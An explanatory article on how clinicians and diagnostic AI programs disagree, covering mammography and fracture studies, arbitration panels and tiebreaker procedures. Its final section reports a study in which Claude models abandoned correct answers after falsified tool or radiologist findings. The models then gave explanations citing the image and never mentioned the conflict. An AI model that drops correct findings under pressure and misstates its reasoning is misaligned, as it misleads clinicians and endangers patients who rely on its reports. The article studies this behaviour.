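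That would not justify ignoring the program. Among 10,000 such women, it would detect roughly 16 cancers that a consultant had dismissed and miss seven that the consultant had found. When one kind of error matters much more than the other, it is better to apply the formula separately to people with and without the disease, which gives the change in sensitivity and in specificity.

Radiologists far outperformed a commercial fracture-detection program in a British study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*). The program's makers had not trained it specifically for this rare condition, in which old fractures can make bones look unusual. Seven radiologists marked fractures on 336 X-ray images from 48 children, then did so again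 at least eight weeks later with the program's marks in view.

On 86 findings, at least five of the seven radiologists, reading alone, had contradicted the program. The radiologists were right on 76 of these. The program had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and raised a false alarm in the other 24.

A single radiologist would have been right in fewer than 88% of all disagreements, because a majority of five is usually more reliable than one person and the count leaves out every finding that split the radiologists more evenly. The average radiologist was right on 84.6% of images and the program on 82.1%. If they had disagreed on a fifth of the images, for example, the radiologist would have been right in only about 56% of those disagreements.

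With the program, the radiologists' accuracy rose to 91.6%, well above what they or the program achieved alone, so a program can help people who are more accurate than it is. The average radiologist changed to the program's answer on 37.3 images and was right to do so on 30.9 of them. According to the formula, these changes add 7.3 percentage points to accuracy, slightly more than the total improvement.

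The published averages also imply that the radiologists switched answers in at least 60% of the cases where only the program was right, and in at most 16% of those where only they were right. The program may not have caused all of these switches, since no comparison group reread the images without it.

The results were less favorable for individual fractures, as the share that radiologists found fell from 79.9% to 77.1%. On average, each radiologist removed 35.3 marks in line with the program, and 16.3 of those had been on real fractures. Accuracy per image doesn't show this loss, because an image with several fractures still counted as correct if the radiologist marked any one of them. As with the mammogram readers, the lack of a mark from the program could lead people to drop something they had correctly seen.

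### When the program agrees

Clinicians sometimes change an answer even when the program agrees with it, although the accounting so far has assumed they don't. In the fracture study, the average radiologist did this on 12.7 images, 6 times for the better and 6.7 times for the worse. In the ear study, the program had agreed with most of the correct diagnoses that clinicians abandoned. These changes look like ordinary variation between readings, and in the fracture study they almost canceled out.

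Agreement can also be a good reason to change a decision. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a program each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not. After one flag the chance of disease is only 6.5%, but after two independent flags it is 83%. A doctor who suspected the disease but would not have treated it may now be right to treat it. If both flags came from the same shadow on an X-ray, the second would add little, and a doctor who assumed the flags were independent would be far too confident.

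Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for such false confirmation among 28 pathology experts estimating percentages of tumor cells, apparently in the experiment on the 25% threshold. They selected cases in which the expert's estimate was off by more than five percentage points both with and without the program. In 78 of these, the program's estimate was wrong in the same direction as the expert's first estimate and within 15 points of it. In another 139, the program's estimate was further from the expert's first one.

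| | Program close to the first estimate | Program further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the program's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave more weight to the program, and felt surer of a wrong answer, when it shared their error. Rosbach and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, but the comparison has weaknesses. When two estimates are close, it is hard to tell which one the final answer follows. The researchers also included the 78 cases only if the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the other two, which left out any case in which the expert escaped the shared error. The confidence figures do not include how sure the experts were about the same images before seeing the advice, so they may already have felt surer about the images with close estimates.

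Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of physicians who used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of them revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. That share alone does not show that the confirmation did harm. Agreement has no effect on anyone in the worked example, yet the clinician who chooses fairly well is wrong in 13 of every 100 cases, and the program shares the error in nine of those 13. Confirmation does harm if the clinician would otherwise have looked again, asked a colleague or ordered another test.

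Agreement is even weaker evidence if the program has seen the clinician's answer. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician. The model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

### More than two possible diagnoses

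When there are only two possible answers, a researcher who knows both accuracies and the rate of disagreement can calculate how often only the clinician was right and how often only the program was. With three or more possible answers, the clinician and the program can disagree and both be wrong, so the researcher has to count the cases where only one was right directly.

In the example, the clinician and the program are both wrong in 9% of cases. Suppose they give the same wrong diagnosis in 5% of all cases and different wrong diagnoses in the other 4%. They now disagree in 21% of cases instead of 17%, but choosing the correct answer whenever either has it would still give only 91% accuracy. In the extra disagreements, switching to the program's answer replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. A study that counted every such switch as a failure to resist bad advice would attribute to the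 program an error the clinician had already made.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person working with a program may settle on an answer that neither of them first proposed. Suppose disagreement led the clinician to re-examine the patient and find the right diagnosis in half of the 4% of cases in which the two give different wrong diagnoses. The highest possible accuracy would then rise to 93%. In the 5% of cases in which both give the same wrong diagnosis, there would be no disagreement to warn the clinician.

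## Procedures that use disagreement as a signal

When a clinician and a program give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so the case deserves a second look. But disagreement is a useful warning only if the two reached their answers independently. Researchers and screening services have tried several procedures that keep the answers separate at first and then alert someone to any conflict. The procedures differ in when the program's answer appears and in who settles the conflict.

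### Answering only when the reader asks

Ordinary CAD shows all its prompts at once. Interactive CAD analyzes the film in advance but shows its assessment of a spot only after the reader selects that spot as suspicious. The reader searches the film with no marks on the screen, then considers the program's assessment of any selected spot when deciding whether to recall the woman.

An interactive program spares readers most of the false prompts. In the British trial, CAD marked the films of 99 of the 120 healthy women. With an interactive program, readers would have seen only the marks on spots they asked about. Because every film would start without marks, an unmarked film would also no longer look like an all-clear. In the laboratory study that AuntMinnie described, participants did slightly better with such a program when targets were rare.

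The drawback is that the program never points out a cancer the reader has not noticed. Suppose a reader immediately recognizes five of ten cancers, hesitates over three and overlooks two. Interactive CAD can affect only the three that made the reader hesitate. It may also do harm there, because a reader who asks about a real cancer that the program has missed gets a negative answer, which could be harder to disregard than the absence of a prompt.

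### An alert on a film the reader has cleared

A program meant to catch overlooked cancers has to point them out without being asked, but it can wait until the radiologist has finished reading. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied such an alert at 12 German screening sites. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without marks and enters a decision. If the radiologist clears a mammogram that the program rates as highly suspicious, an alert appears and outlines the suspicious area. The radiologist must then look again and accept or reject the alert. As usual in Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague before any decision to recall the woman.

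At least one radiologist used the program for 260,739 women. The program rated 3,959 of their films (1.5%) high enough for an alert, but it displayed only 2,233 alerts because it shows one only if the radiologist has cleared the film. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 91 cancers for every 1,000 alerts shown. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in this group.

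Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in writing that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. For 152,970 of the women, only one of the two radiologists used the program, and the other might have flagged some of the same films. Also, 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form that does not always become dangerous, so finding it does not always help the woman. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct.

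The program also did better in the wider comparison. After statistical adjustment, screening with the program found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, at about the same recall rate. But the radiologists chose film by film whether to use the program, and some used it mainly for films it had already labeled "normal". The adjustment was designed to correct for this, but random assignment would have been more reliable.

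Those "normal" labels appeared in the worklist before anyone read the film, so the radiologists' first opinions were not fully independent. They typically spent 16 seconds on a film with the label and 30 seconds on one with neither a label nor an alert. They still sent 8,032 films labeled "normal" for discussion, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancers. That is about 2.5 cancers per 1,000 films, compared with 91 per 1,000 alerts. A disagreement was much more likely to reveal a cancer when the program rated the film suspicious and the radiologist did not. This is partly by design, since the alert covers only the films the program rates most suspicious, while "normal" covers more than half of all films.

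### Sending disagreements to a panel

A radiologist who receives an alert has to judge their own decision, but screening services can instead pass the conflict to a panel. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI program each read the films of 54,991 women independently. If any of the three flagged a film, it went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2025) reports the panel's decisions by which of the three had flagged the film. The last column below divides the number of cancers by the number of flagged films.

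| Who flagged the film | Films | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers per 1,000 flagged films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 97 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 283 |

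The panel recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the film as when only the AI had. Yet it found about twice as many cancers per 1,000 films among the films only the AI had flagged. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the researchers take this as a sign that radiologists rely less on the AI than on a colleague, which could reduce its benefit.

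This suggests, but does not prove, that the panel should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The more selective a panel is, the higher the share of cancers among the women it recalls. Suppose the AI-only films consisted of 19 obvious cancers and 1,867 harmless oddities, while the radiologists' films were mostly borderline. A panel that applied the same standard to both would recall few women from the first group and find cancer in most of them. Whether the panel should have recalled more women depends on how many of the 1,800 it did not recall had cancer, which the analysis does not include. To match the 14.2% recall rate, the panel would have had to recall about 181 more of them. If 3.4% of those had cancer, it would have found six more cancers, but the true number could be zero or much higher.

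The votes also differed, because two radiologists had cleared each film that only the AI flagged, while the other radiologist and the AI had cleared each film that only one radiologist flagged. A panel of radiologists could reasonably give more weight to two colleagues' opinions than to one. The researchers also note that the signs may have been subtler on the films only the AI flagged.

The films with two flags are better evidence, because at least one radiologist was suspicious of each film. The panel recalled more women when the second flag came from another radiologist than when it came from the AI, but it found nine cancers in the first group and 61 in the second. The panel may therefore have given too little weight to the AI's all-clears as well as its flags. Of the 623 women it recalled against the AI's assessment, 605 did not have cancer. Following the AI would have spared those women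 a recall but missed the cancers of the other 18.

A study in Aberdeen gave similar results for films that only AI had flagged. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran a different program on the films of 10,889 women and kept its output hidden until the routine double reading was complete. If the program flagged a woman whom the readers had not recalled, they reviewed her film again. These 1,345 reviews led to 55 recalls (4.1%) and found 11 cancers, or about eight per 1,000 reviewed films. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised detection by about 10%.

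Most of these reviews (63%) took 30 seconds or less. In more than half of the dismissals, readers explained that the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram. That is a sound reason to overrule a program if it cannot make the same comparison. But a previous panel can also be wrong. Four of the 11 cancers had gone to arbitration during routine reading, without a recall, before the program flagged them.

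### Following up the women a panel did not recall

De Vries and colleagues do not yet have three-year follow-up, but a British study of a different program does. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old films of 45,602 women from two London centers, together with records of the cancers they developed over the next 39 months. One version of the procedure kept both original readers' decisions, and the other replaced the second reader's with those of Google's AI. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that each center would normally send to arbitration. The table shows the share of cancers flagged by at least one of the two readers, counting the AI as a reader, and the share still marked for recall after arbitration.

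| When the cancer came to light | Two readers: flagged | Two readers: recalled | Reader and AI: flagged | Reader and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

With the AI, the first stage flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that were found later. Arbitration then dismissed about three-quarters of these flags, and the two procedures detected cancer at about the same rate.

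In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI's flags for 2,400 women, of whom 93, or about one in 26, had cancer or developed it within 39 months. Among the women they recalled, the figure was one in five. The arbitrators were therefore fairly good at choosing whom to recall, although their choices delayed diagnosis for some women.

Recalling all 93 women would not necessarily have found their cancers, since some may have been too small to confirm at the time. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women. The AI had not marked the cancer in 36 of these, so the arbitrators may have correctly dismissed a harmless spot. It had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24.

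This follow-up makes it more plausible that the Stockholm panel dismissed some real cancers, but it cannot show how many. The program, readers and screening interval all differed, and the London arbitrators' decisions did not affect any patients.

A Swedish randomized trial also reported follow-up, but it tested a different procedure, in which AI chose whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that 82 cancers emerged between screenings over two years among 53,043 women screened with AI, and 93 among 52,872 screened without it. The difference of 11 could easily be chance, and these totals do not show what happened after particular disagreements.

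### The cost of arbitration

Replacing one of two readers with AI removes one human reading per woman but usually creates more disagreements. In 2021, researchers simulated the change with 275,900 past examinations from Britain and Hungary, and the share that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. For every 1,000 women, the service would avoid 1,000 second readings but arbitrate 90 more cases. The total work would fall by 45% if an arbitration takes as long as an ordinary reading, or by 30% if it takes four times as long.

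The increase depends heavily on which cases a service arbitrated before. In the London study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the center that had arbitrated only disagreements, by 22% at the center that had already arbitrated every proposed recall, and by 53% across both. Some of the extra disagreements may also have existed before but gone unnoticed. The second readers in the 2021 data could look at the first reader's opinion, and people who can see a colleague's answer will probably contradict it less often than a program without access to it.

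The increase was much smaller in simulations with 149,105 screening examinations from the Australian state of Victoria, where the first two readers work independently. Replacing one of them with AI raised third readings by about 12% and cut human readings by 48% overall. The simulated service found 33 more cancers and recalled 354 fewer healthy women. Another simulation used AI to decide which films needed only one reader. When 90% of films went to a single reader, with no second reader who might disagree, the service found 35 fewer cancers and recalled 425 more healthy women.

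The Australian researchers also varied how often the third reader deferred to the AI, regardless of which side was right. If the third reader always sides with the AI, the service is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. In Victoria that would have meant finding 75.0% of cancers, compared with 79.8% under the existing system and 82.3% with an independent third reader. The service lost its advantage in cancer detection once the third reader switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of disagreements. The same deference helped a radiologist working alone, because this AI was more accurate than the average radiologist.

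These gains are probably too optimistic. The simulated third readers recalled 97.5% of women with cancer, matching the rate for real third readers when two radiologists disagreed. The London arbitrators recalled only about a quarter of the later cancers that reached them in the AI version. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with the same version of Google's program and predicted that detection would rise by 17.7%. When real readers settled the disagreements in London, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. The two studies covered different groups of women, but a simulation is clearly a poor guide if it assumes that panels will treat cases flagged by a program like those flagged by a colleague.

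### A tiebreaker who sees neither answer

If panels treat AI differently because they know where a suspicion came from, one remedy is not to tell them. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the program judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, and with only two possible answers, that opinion breaks the tie. Nobody has to decide whether to trust the program. The accuracy of the procedure is:

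accuracy = share both get right + (share only the program gets right × tiebreaker's accuracy there) + (share only the first person gets right × tiebreaker's accuracy there)

In the earlier example, the clinician and the program were both right in 74% of cases, only the program in 11% and only the clinician in 6%. A tiebreaker who was right in 80% of the disagreements would bring overall accuracy to 87.6%, higher than the clinician or the program alone. But people disagree with a program most often on difficult cases, so a tiebreaker will usually be less accurate on disagreements than on other cases.

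In pooled data from ten datasets, when only the program was right, tiebreakers agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its answer as advice. When only the first person was right, tiebreakers backed that person 47% of the time, whereas advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Because the program was right more often than it was wrong, the gains outweighed the losses, and using tiebreakers was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people advice. Its average accuracy was higher in all ten datasets, although the difference was negligible in one. Expert endoscopists judging growths in the bowel gained about two points, and dermatologists in the larger skin-cancer dataset gained about three.

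The comparison favors the procedure because the procedure uses a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while the advised person works alone. A fairer test would also give the advised person a colleague to consult. Berger and colleagues also created their tiebreakers by pairing answers from existing experiments. A real tiebreaker would know that every case was in dispute and might judge the cases differently.

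The procedure does not clearly beat the program itself either. Multiplying the rates above by the frequency of each kind of disagreement gives a gain of about eight points over an unaided person, roughly what copying the program would achieve. Its advantage over copying is that a person has endorsed every final answer. When the tiebreaker was among the least accurate third of people, the procedure did slightly worse than advice, but with a tiebreaker from the top third it did 6 to 17 points better, depending on the first person's skill. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every case and save its best diagnosticians for the disagreements.

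### Models that change their answer when contradicted

In all these procedures, the program's answer stays the same whatever the clinician thinks of it. But a conversational model may change its answer once the clinician objects. If its first answer was right, the clinician then gets false confirmation instead of a warning.

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested this in August 2026 with four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. The researchers then gave it a false finding that contradicted the correct answer and asked again. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to use or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only questions the model had first answered correctly.

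| Model | Gave up its correct answer after the tool's finding | After the radiologist's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

If the program in the earlier example deferred to mistaken clinicians as often as Opus 5 deferred to the supposed radiologist, only two or three of its 11 correct warnings per 100 cases would remain.

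Roy and colleagues used few questions, although they had planned to use 251. They also caution that the two conditions differed in more than the name of the source. The model always saw the radiologist's claim, but it saw the tool's claim only if it used the tool. Sonnet 5 did not use the tool for seven of its 15 questions, so the tool could hardly have misled it on those. Opus 5's resistance to the tool is also less impressive than it looks. It gave the same answer on 16 of 18 questions whether the tool's finding was true or false, which suggests that it mostly ignored the tool.

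A model that is right three times out of four may do well to defer to a radiologist who is right nine times out of ten, and these models were given no indication that the radiologist's claim might be false. But the model's second answer then largely repeats the radiologist's opinion, so a radiologist who treats it as independent support is counting the same evidence twice.

When the models switched to a wrong answer, they almost never mentioned a conflict with the claim in their explanations, and they usually cited the image as their reason. Opus 5, for example, first described a normally curved diaphragm and no sign of overinflated lungs. After reading the radiologist's supposed finding, it reported overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm. Telling the models to check automated findings against the image seemed to make three of them more resistant to the tool, but the differences were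 not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the models still mentioned no conflict in their explanations.

A clinician can preserve any disagreement with the model by getting its answer first and recording it. The trial analysis that Amoei and colleagues describe suggests that stating an opinion before the model answers may be enough to lose the disagreement.
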